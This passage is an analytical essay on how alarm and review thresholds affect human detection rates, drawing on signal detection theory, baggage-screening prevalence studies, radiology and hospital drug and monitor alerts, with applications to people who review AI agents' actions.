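Some decline in the catch rate is rational. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the operator's evidence must be if the alarm is real than if it is false. The operator should confirm when this ratio exceeds

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss),

where p is the share of alarms that are real. In the example, (1 − p)/p is about 15 at the high threshold and 38 at the low one. Whatever the costs, an ideal operator therefore requires about 2.5 times as strong a ratio at the low threshold.

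The effect on the catch rate depends on the operator's sensitivity. An ideal operator with a d′ of 2 who catches 90 percent of real alarms at the high threshold would catch about 80 percent at the low one. The alarm and operator together would detect 7.6 events, slightly more than the 7.2 at the high threshold. With a d′ of 0.9, the operator's evidence is weaker, so the rarity of real alarms affects decisions more. The catch rate would fall to 61 percent, but the share of false alarms wrongly confirmed would also fall, from 65 percent to 27 percent. The rarity of real alarms could therefore explain the whole decline in the example if the operator is a poor judge of alarms, but with a good judge, much of the decline would need another cause, such as haste, fatigue or distrust of the alarm.

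Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well an alarm and an operator can perform together with an ideal alarm threshold and ideal operator criteria. In their version, the operator also looks at the data when the alarm is silent, but requires more evidence than after an alarm. They tried different alarm thresholds, gave the operator the best criteria for each, and kept the combination with the highest joint d′. They assumed that the alarm's errors are independent of the operator's.

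Combining the alarm and the operator often brought only small gains. An alarm and an operator that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. An alarm with a d′ of 2 and an operator with a d′ of 1 can reach about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. Trusting the alarm slightly too much or too little can then make the pair perform worse than the better of the two alone. Meyer and Kuchar leave out workload, although they note that an alarm may increase or reduce it.

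### Where people depart from the optimum

In experiments, people usually adjust their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with advice from a computer that was right 93 percent of the time. Each of the three experiments had 36 to 40 participants.

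The advice raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, but ideal use of it would have added another 0.69. The best criterion was 1.19 standard deviations from neutral, towards whichever colour the computer had named. Participants moved theirs by an estimated 0.54 for one colour and 0.60 for the other, about half as far as they should have. They would have done better by relying entirely on whichever was more sensitive, themselves or the computer. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment made little difference.

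*Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 127 people that varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the advice. Participants always fell short of the optimum, and by the most when the advice was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Meyer and Kuchar describe a different problem, which arises with poor advice. In a simulated production task, people kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the system.

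If operators were equally slow to adjust when real alarms became rarer, their catch rate would fall less than an ideal operator's. With a d′ of 2 and half the ideal adjustment, it would drop from 90 to about 85 percent in the example, and the low threshold would detect more events than the high one. This is only an extrapolation, because Bartlett and McCarley measured how people responded to a computer's advice on each image and did not vary how often its warnings were false.

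Experiments that did vary the share of real alarms suggest a steeper decline. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, cites a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues in which people responded more slowly and less often to alarms that were less likely to be real. Bartlett and McCarley cite another 1995 study, by Bliss and colleagues, in which people who couldn't check the data tended to match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. An operator who did this in the example would respond to 2.6 percent of alarms at the low threshold and 6.1 percent at the high one. The pair would detect about 0.5 events at the high threshold, twice the 0.25 at the low one, but would miss almost all events at either threshold.

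The people who choose thresholds make mistakes too. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold for a warning about faulty products in a simulated factory. The students knew how common faults were and what each kind of error cost, and they could change the threshold after every 10 products. One group also saw what share of faulty products and what share of intact products would trigger a warning. Another group saw how likely a product was to be faulty after a warning and after no warning. No group's thresholds were optimal, but the last group came closest. Botzer and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues, in which people made about 30 percent of their adjustments in the wrong direction but performed nearly as well overall as with an automatic optimal threshold.

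### A lower threshold that improved detection

The experiments by Wickens and Colcombe are the clearest evidence here that more false alarms do not always make the operator and alarm perform worse together. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a rough stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An imperfect alarm helped them. Twelve pilots used an alarm that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve used one with a lower threshold, which made four false alarms for every miss.

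The pilots with the lower threshold distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much better (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and steered more accurately. Their responses were about a second slower in some conditions, which fits the idea that frequent false alarms slow people's reactions.

Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better steering to how pilots treat the alarm's silence, as distinct from how they treat its alerts. With a low threshold, the alarm misses few conflicts, so pilots can trust its silence and spend less time watching the traffic display. The improvement in detection is harder to explain. Slower responses may have helped by giving conflicts more time to become obvious. The second alarm was also slightly more sensitive (d′ of 1.54 against 1.33), but Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this explains such a large difference.

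The change in threshold was smaller than in the example. Alarms rose from 46 to 58 per 80 aircraft, and about 70 percent of them were still real. About half of the aircraft were on a conflict course, far more than a pilot would meet in practice. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about applying the result where most alarms are false. The benefit of trusting silence also depends on the operator having something to watch between alarms, so a reviewer who sees only the items sent for review doesn't gain it from a lower threshold.

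### Graded alarms

An alarm can also show how likely an event is, which might avoid the choice between the two thresholds in the example. It could sound all 367 times but mark the 130 alarms that would also have passed the high threshold. If the operator checked those as carefully as before and ignored the other 237, the alarm and operator together would still detect 7.2 events. Any real events the operator caught among the other 237 would add to that total, up to about 8.6 at a catch rate of 90 percent. Hospitals use the same idea in tiered drug alerts.

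Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this kind of alarm in 1988, with four levels from no signal to an urgent alarm. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm did not affect a tracking task that participants did at the same time, but it improved their responses to the monitored events when the tracking was difficult. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) also found that graded alarms helped people respond to real alarms rather than false ones, especially under a high workload.

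Later results are less encouraging. In each of their experiments, Wickens and Colcombe also tested a three-level alarm with an intermediate warning for near misses and narrow conflicts, and found no general benefit. Pilots steered slightly worse with the three-level alarm when the threshold was higher. When the threshold was lower, the alarm made them less accurate at detecting conflicts during difficult steering, which is when the 1988 experiment had found a benefit.

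Bartlett and McCarley gave participants a number for the strength of the computer's evidence in two of their three experiments. Ideal use of that number would have raised d′ by about 0.3 more than ideal use of the colour alone. In practice, advice with the number raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58, while advice without it raised d′ by 0.55. Participants seem to have ignored the number, perhaps to save effort. Bartlett and McCarley list six earlier studies in which people performed better with graded cues and two that found no benefit. High workload doesn't reliably predict when grading will help.

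## Searching baggage X-rays for rare weapons

A lower alarm threshold changes both the number of alarms and the share that are real (the base rate), so either could explain a fall in the operator's catch rate. Visual search experiments come closer to isolating the base rate, because people look for the same targets in the same kind of picture while the experimenter changes how often a target appears, or its "prevalence". People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

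In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays, and reported whether each contained a target. They could look for as long as they liked and learned after each response whether it was right. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

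People might miss rare targets for several reasons. They might require more evidence before reporting a target (a higher criterion) or stop searching sooner. They might also see the target but press the wrong key out of habit, after hundreds of pictures without one.

### Slips, early quitting and the criterion

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested for slips by adding an undo key. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, birds, clothes and other objects. Only ten had the key, which let them reverse their last response while looking at the next picture. Nobody received feedback.

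| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no undo key | Missed, undo key, before corrections | Missed, undo key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, participants with the undo key corrected more than half of their misses, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves, but their data don't support a claim that strong. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4 to 10 percent as targets became rarer, and with ten people and 20 rare targets each, the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real effect of that size. The block with the rarest targets was also five times as long as the others, so fatigue may have played a part.

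The same data show that slips can easily be mistaken for a higher criterion. Results with the undo key showed that many of the misses were slips. Yet without the key, false alarms fell from 0.70 to 0.22 to 0.06 percent as tools became rarer. Combined with the average miss rates, these give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three base rates, as if participants had only raised their criterion. A short delay between approving an agent's action and executing it could, like the undo key, give the reviewer a chance to correct a slip.

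Slips don't seem to explain the whole effect. When Wolfe and colleagues later penalised people for responding too fast, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest people may have waited before starting to search, or the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit.

In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) put targets in 98 percent of simulated bags, as described in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. If fast, habitual responses cause the errors, people who nearly always see a target should start to report one too quickly. False alarms did rise, but "target present" responses did not speed up, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2010) in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. Wolfe and Van Wert also found that the criterion and the time people took to report "no target" changed with the base rate, but sensitivity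 did not.

Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that the base rate changes how much evidence a person needs to call an object a target and how long they search before giving up. Eye tracking supports the second effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats in X-Ray Baggage*, a review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rarer. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many misses happen because the person never looks at the target, and needing more evidence to call an object a target can't cause those misses.

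Wandering attention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), provides the most comprehensive evidence on the criterion. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a base rate of 40 to 60 percent with one of 1 to 30 percent. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rarer, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which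 can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't obtain usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

Feedback after every response increased the shift by about one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback keeps reminding people how rare targets are. Without it, the effect can weaken or reverse, so that in some tasks where people classify one item at a time, they begin to count borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. In Weatherford (2021), people checking faces against ID cards accepted more fakes when only 10 percent were fake, and feedback made this worse. Someone who approves an agent's actions seldom learns whether an approval was right, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how far that person's criterion would move.

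Most of these experiments also compare rare targets with common ones, whereas lowering a review threshold usually makes already rare harm even rarer among the reviewed items. Signal detection theory ties the criterion to the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a drop in the base rate from 8 to 2.75 percent is nearly half as large as a drop from 50 to 8 percent, though it is much smaller in percentage points.

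### Tests on screeners and radiologists

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found the effect in professionals, both US Transportation Security Administration officers and radiologists. In their meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an experiment in which professional screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour. The experiment confirmed the prevalence effect, and screeners maintained their performance for the full hour, with or without a break every 20 minutes, although their readiness to report a threat changed. In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners' catch rate fell over a session only when they inspected many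 images per minute. This suggests that a fast pace can lower the catch rate independently of how rare threats are.

Buser also found that d′ can be misleading for baggage X-rays. The usual formula assumes that evidence varies equally with and without a threat, but images with threats seem to vary more, probably because some weapons are obvious and others almost hidden. If a screener raised the criterion and lowered false rejections from 14 to 5 percent, d′ would rise by about 0.22 even if skill stayed the same by the alternative measure Buser recommends. A real loss of skill of that size could therefore go unnoticed in studies that rely on d′.

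The main contrary evidence comes from radiology. In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Fleck and Mitroff consider this plausible because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, so they are unlikely to make the hasty slips of someone who takes under three seconds per picture.

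However, Gur's team measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate over all possible criteria. Changing only the criterion moves a person along the curve without changing the area. The null result is therefore evidence against a loss of sensitivity but provides little evidence about the criterion. In 2008, the team reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion.

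In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

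The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A shift in criterion alone would not fit these averages well. The laboratory figures give a d′ of about 1.8. At that sensitivity, a radiologist who reduced false positives to 20 percent would miss about 17 percent of cancers rather than 30 percent. Early quitting or poorer sensitivity in the clinic could explain the gap, but so could chance, because the 20 percent figure represents only 10 false positives in 50 healthy cases.

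The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' scans, so low motivation is an unlikely cause of the extra misses. Interruptions or time pressure in the clinic could still have caused them, and no experiment could raise prevalence to 50 percent there without the radiologists noticing.

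### The best criterion when harm is rarer

An ideal reviewer, like the ideal alarm operator, would require a likelihood ratio of at least β before rejecting an item. To find the resulting catch rate, let x be the strength of the evidence, in standard deviations above the average for harmless items. Evidence of strength x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as probable from a harmful item as from a harmless one. Setting this ratio equal to β gives the best criterion:

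x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, so β is one tenth of the odds against harm. The base rates below come from the four-group example, before and after the manager adds group C.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 8% | 2.75% |
| Odds against harm | 11.5 to 1 | 35.4 to 1 |
| β | 1.15 | 3.54 |
| Best criterion, x | 1.07 | 1.63 |
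| Catch rate | 82% | 64% |
| False rejection rate | 14% | 5% |

The catch rate falls by 18 percentage points even though the reviewer is as skilled as before. The miss rate is the area under the curve for harmful items that lies on the wrong side of the threshold x, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding area under the curve for harmless items.

Whether this matters depends on what the wrong rejections cost. Suppose the larger queue holds 2,000 items, 55 of them harmful, and that a miss costs $1,000 and a wrong rejection $100. Under the old criterion, the reviewer would miss about 10 harmful items and wrongly reject 277 harmless ones, losing about $37,400. Under the new criterion, they would miss about 20 and wrongly reject 100, losing about $29,600. The change saves about $7,800, though a designer who noticed only the lower catch rate might conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

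When the threshold changes only slightly, the reviewer's shift in criterion has no first-order effect on the loss, provided that reviewer and designer weigh the errors alike. The extra misses still appear in the condition for the joint optimum, but at the best criterion, fewer wrong rejections reduce the loss by as much as the extra misses increase it. The fixed-accuracy rule is then correct for small changes, provided that c includes the loss from wrong rejections. The four-group example leaves out wrong rejections, so nothing in it offsets a falling catch rate.

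Even with an ideal criterion, some extra reviews aren't worthwhile. If only the 500 riskiest items went to review and the 15 harmful ones among the rest went ahead, the loss would be about $28,600. With 2,000 items under review, the loss would be $1,000 higher, not counting the time spent on the 1,500 extra reviews.

### When a lower catch rate does harm

The argument fails if the reviewer and the designer disagree about costs. Suppose a wrong rejection really costs $20, because the agent can easily try something else, but the reviewer still treats it as a tenth of a miss. Moving from the old criterion to the new one then costs $9,900 in extra misses and saves only $3,500 in wrong rejections. Reviewers could easily come to weigh errors this way if colleagues complain about every delay and nobody traces misses back to the reviewers. Evans and colleagues raise a related concern about medical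 screening, arguing that doubting one has seen something very rare is usually sensible but may be a poor habit when a miss is so serious.

Lower sensitivity increases the loss even when the costs match. If d′ falls to 1.5 in the larger queue and a wrong rejection again costs $100, the best the reviewer can do is catch 46 percent of harmful items and wrongly reject 6 percent of harmless ones. Both errors are more frequent than at a d′ of 2, so no savings from fewer wrong rejections offset the extra misses, and the loss rises from $29,600 to about $40,300.

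Early quitting lowers both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, so it looks more like a higher criterion. Suppose the reviewer approves 500 items, a quarter of the total, without looking at the part that matters, and judges the others as before. The catch rate drops to 48 percent and false rejections to 3.9 percent. A reviewer who reached the same catch rate by raising the criterion would wrongly reject only about 2.1 percent. Quitting early adds about $6,400 to the loss and saves at most $2,500, the full cost of 500 reviews at $5 each.

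### Planted test images

Airports can make threats seem less rare by using threat image projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs into the X-rays of real bags and alerts screeners when they have found one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require such a system. According to Buser, airports typically add these images to about 1 to 4 percent of bags. Real threats are so rare that the inserted ones make up nearly all the threats a screener sees. But laboratory studies treat 1 to 4 percent as low prevalence, so threat image projection probably reduces the prevalence effect without removing it.

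The experimental evidence for planting is fairly good. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only with short bursts of pictures in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

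Becker and colleagues tested a version closer to the airport system. In one block, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes in 250 pictures, 10 percent of which contained a T. In another block, they saw 250 similar pictures plus 50 extra ones with feedback. Half of the students saw the extra pictures in a single burst, and half of those pictures contained a T. The other students saw extra pictures that all contained a T and were scattered through the block. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary pictures by about the same amount, and neither noticeably raised false alarms. Students took 8 percent longer to report that there was no T, on top of the time they spent on the extra pictures.

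False alarms were below 2.2 percent in every condition, though, so a small increase would have been hard to detect. It is uncertain whether a reviewer who already rejects 5 percent of harmless items would also improve without rejecting more of them.

Planted items may improve detection only of the kinds of harm they resemble. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for both a T and an O, detection of each letter improved more the more often that letter appeared in the planted pictures. Eye tracking showed that people became more likely to look at objects resembling the planted targets, but did not inspect more objects overall or change their criterion. A final experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

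In a phone game about airport screening, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. But if detection depends on how often each kind of item appears, planting many guns would do little to help screeners find an unusual explosive. Planting obvious file deletions would likewise do little to help reviewers find a subtle data leak.

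The money for planting test cases could instead be spent on other measures, such as a second reader. In an experiment on breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. But a second reader takes far more time, so planting could still be cheaper.

Raising the base rate can take many planted items. Adding n harmful test items to the queue of 2,000 items, 55 of which are harmful, gives a base rate of (55 + n)/(2,000 + n). This reaches 8 percent when n is about 114, which adds 5.7 percent to the number of items to review and costs $570 at $5 each.

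If the reviewer responds by returning to the criterion that is best at 8 percent, they catch about 10 more real harmful items and wrongly reject about 177 more harmless ones. When a wrong rejection costs $100, planting prevents $9,900 of harm but costs $17,700 in wrong rejections plus the $570, which is a net loss. When a wrong rejection costs $20, planting saves about $5,800 overall. The break-even point is about $53, or one nineteenth of the cost of a miss. Planting to change the criterion therefore makes sense only if the reviewer is too reluctant to reject. If planting mainly directs attention to the right places, as in the eye-tracking experiment, it could help without the extra wrong rejections.

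Planted items can also be used to measure the catch rate, and researchers have tested people who supervise coding agents in the same way, with planted commands. Buser found that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener for a reasonably reliable score. A reviewer who saw 114 planted items a day would reach that number in one day, while one who inspected 500 images a day, 2 percent of them planted, would need ten days.

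The score is meaningful only if screeners can't recognise the planted X-rays. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that artifacts make some of them look unrealistic, and Buser gives the share as about a third. A screener could learn to spot the artifacts and score well while missing real weapons. Buser nevertheless concludes from data from a European airport that scores on planted X-rays can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats.

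## Medication and monitor alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks it for known interactions with the patient's other drugs. If it finds one that is severe enough, an alert interrupts the doctor, who can accept it by cancelling the order or stopping the other drug, or override it. The severity at which alerts start to interrupt people is a review threshold. Two hospitals can use the same list of interactions but set different thresholds, so comparing their records can show how clinicians treat the same warnings under each threshold. However, the doctor who sees the alert also wrote the order, and may defend it more readily than a reviewer would defend an AI agent's action.

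### The same interactions at two hospitals

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital had three tiers of alerts. The other interrupted doctors for every alert, according to *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), a presentation published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how the three tiers worked in outpatient clinics of the same health system. The software blocked a few combinations outright, such as nitrate heart drugs with sildenafil, interrupted the doctor for moderately severe interactions, and displayed the mildest as information that needed no response.

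| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100 percent acceptance rate is uninformative because the software did not let doctors override those alerts. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from the same presentation, labels the figure "hard stop". The blocked combinations hardly affect the totals, since they made up only 0.2 percent of alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009). The 34 percent rate is more worrying because doctors at the untiered hospital overrode about two thirds of the alerts that the other hospital considered too dangerous to override.

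The moderately severe alerts are the useful ones to compare for thresholds, because doctors at both hospitals saw them and could override them. Doctors accepted 29 percent of these alerts at the hospital where mild alerts didn't interrupt them, and 10 percent at the hospital where mild alerts did. The explanation on the slide is that fewer interruptions meant less alert fatigue. If that is right, the process is the same as in the four-group example, where adding group C made the reviewer miss more of the harm in A and B.

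Tiering can remove a large share of interruptions. In the outpatient clinics, Paterno counted 16,603 alerts over the same year, of which 73 blocked the order, 3,770 were moderately severe and 12,760 were mild. If the untiered hospital had a similar mix, its doctors saw about 3.4 mild alerts for every moderately severe one. They accepted 10 percent of alerts overall and 10 percent of the moderately severe ones, so they must have accepted about 10 percent of the mild ones too. They seem to have singled out the most dangerous combinations but treated moderately severe and mild alerts much the same.

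On these assumptions, the lower threshold led to more changed prescriptions in total, about 44 for every 100 moderately severe alerts, compared with 29 at the tiered hospital. But it led to 34 more changes for mild interactions and 19 fewer for moderately severe ones. Even if interruptions had no drawbacks and every accepted alert prevented harm, the lower threshold would be worthwhile only if a mild interaction did at least 56 percent as much harm as a moderately severe one.

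The gap may have causes other than fatigue. The hospitals had different ordering systems, doctors and patients. The tiers also showed doctors how serious each warning was, much like the graded alarms in laboratory experiments. The outpatient clinics, which had the same three tiers as the tiered hospital, offer a rough comparison. Clinicians there accepted 46 percent of moderately severe alerts, 17 points more than at the tiered hospital. A gap nearly as large as the 19 points between the two hospitals can therefore arise with no difference in threshold. Acceptance also varied by drug pair, from 28 percent for one common combination to 63 percent for another.

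Tiers also tend to differ in how forcefully the software intervenes. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital's system intercepted 97 percent of the prescriptions it flagged at its mandatory level, 54 percent at its warning level and 1 percent at its reminder level. Severity and force rise together in such a system, so the figures can't separate their effects on the interception rate.

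### Accepting an alert and judging it correctly

A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice, so an override is not necessarily a miss. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. The reasons doctors gave most often, together accounting for most overrides, were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33 percent) or adjust the dose (27 percent).

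Many other alerts are correct about the drugs but irrelevant to the patient, as *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) reports. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022), only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, doctors had already dealt with the interaction or it didn't matter for that patient.

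The acceptance rate mixes correct and needless changes. It equals

p·h + (1 − p)·f,

where p is the base rate (here, the share of alerts that should change the prescription), h is the catch rate, and f is the false rejection rate, the share of needless alerts that doctors accept anyway. Suppose one in eleven of the moderately severe alerts at both hospitals should have changed the prescription. Doctors at both could then have caught every one of these. The acceptance rates of 29 and 10 percent would follow if the doctors also accepted 22 percent of the needless alerts at the tiered hospital and 1 percent at the untiered one. In that case, the untiered hospital would have had the better doctors. If its doctors instead accepted alerts at random, they caught only 10 percent of the interactions that mattered. The comparison can't tell these cases apart.

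A very low acceptance rate limits the catch rate, which can't exceed the acceptance rate divided by p, the share of alerts that should change the prescription. If p is one in eleven and doctors accept only 3 percent of alerts, they catch at most a third of the interactions that matter. This limit assumes that cancelling a drug is the right response, but a doctor who overrides the alert and then monitors the patient may also prevent the harm.

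Estimating the catch rate requires checking whether the overrides were right. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers 38,409 very severe alerts at a large teaching hospital, of which doctors overrode 88 percent. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2 percent of those. If the reviewed overrides were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 2.8 percent of all alerts and accepted 11.8 percent. The catch rate would then be 81 percent if every acceptance was right, or 68 percent if only half were. A hospital where doctors override nearly nine alerts in ten may still have a fairly high catch rate, provided the pharmacists found most of the mistakes.

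Repeating this kind of check under different loads would come closer to measuring how a threshold affects the catch rate. A 2011 chart review by Miller and colleagues, cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), did something similar. Experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor they could link to these mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This supports the idea that low-value alerts make people miss important ones, although patients with more alerts may also have had more complicated cases.

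### Reminders and clinicians' workload

The study by Ancker and colleagues has far more data but doesn't measure whether responses were right. It covers 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City who received about 1.27 million reminders between 2010 and mid-2013 to give recommended care, such as a vaccine or a cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. For each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year, acceptance fell by 10 percent.

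These estimates come from one statistical model, so each holds the other factor constant. Repeats are a rough sign of low-value reminders, so this is one of the few field studies that separate rough measures of volume and the base rate. The model also adjusted for the clinician's sex and profession, participation in a federal records programme, visits per year, drug alerts per visit and how many illnesses patients had. The number of visits per year made no detectable difference to how responsive clinicians were.

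If the 30 percent effect is causal, many of these clinicians would have accepted more reminders in total had they received fewer. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit. One more would raise the number of reminders by 31 percent but cut the acceptance rate by 30 percent, so the clinician would accept about 8 percent fewer in total. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 percent fewer accepted reminders to 8 percent more.

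The association may not be causal, because the study compared different clinicians and did not change anyone's load. Ignoring reminders may also increase their number, because an ignored reminder can return at the next visit. Such associations are hard to interpret. For example, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders almost twice as often, which Ancker and colleagues suspect reflects an unmeasured difference between patients.

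They also tested whether clinicians gradually stop responding to a new reminder. Responses peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders, and that one was for flu vaccination, which becomes less relevant as the season goes on. A 2012 study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. The drug alerts in their own data were no help on this or any other question about load, because acceptance was already below 1 percent and could hardly fall further.

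### Nurses and monitor alarms

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 13 percent were actionable in intensive care and 1 percent on an ordinary ward.

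They then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. The table gives the modelled times, grouped by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Recent non-actionable alarms | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
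| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The increase from the first group to each of the others was statistically significant, but the increase from the second to the third was not. The raw times on the ward were also less regular than the modelled ones. The median was 9.8 minutes in the first group and 8.3 in the last, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 18 minutes in the first group and at least 58 in the last. After many false alarms, nurses apparently still answered half of the alarms promptly but left others for a very long time.

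Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse who is busy elsewhere will respond late and may also let alarms pile up. If a restless baby keeps dislodging a sensor, the nurse has good reason to think the next alarm is less urgent. The slower response might be a sensible adjustment to a lower base rate, as with the ideal criterion in baggage screening.

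A larger follow-up at the same hospital gives some support to this more favourable interpretation. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the follow-up covered 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but CHOP says nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. They may have had other clues about which children were in trouble. The average may also understate their response time, because if a child recovers before the nurse arrives, there may be no sign that the alarm was actionable. Fifty alarms are too few to establish whether nurses respond more slowly to emergencies after many false alarms.

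Some staff respond to excessive alarms by changing the threshold themselves. The 2026 review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* cites cases of staff deliberately disabling or avoiding alarms after earlier ones had exhausted nurses. Of the 48 studies of alerting in the review, 30 reported mainly negative effects.

### Hospitals that changed the threshold

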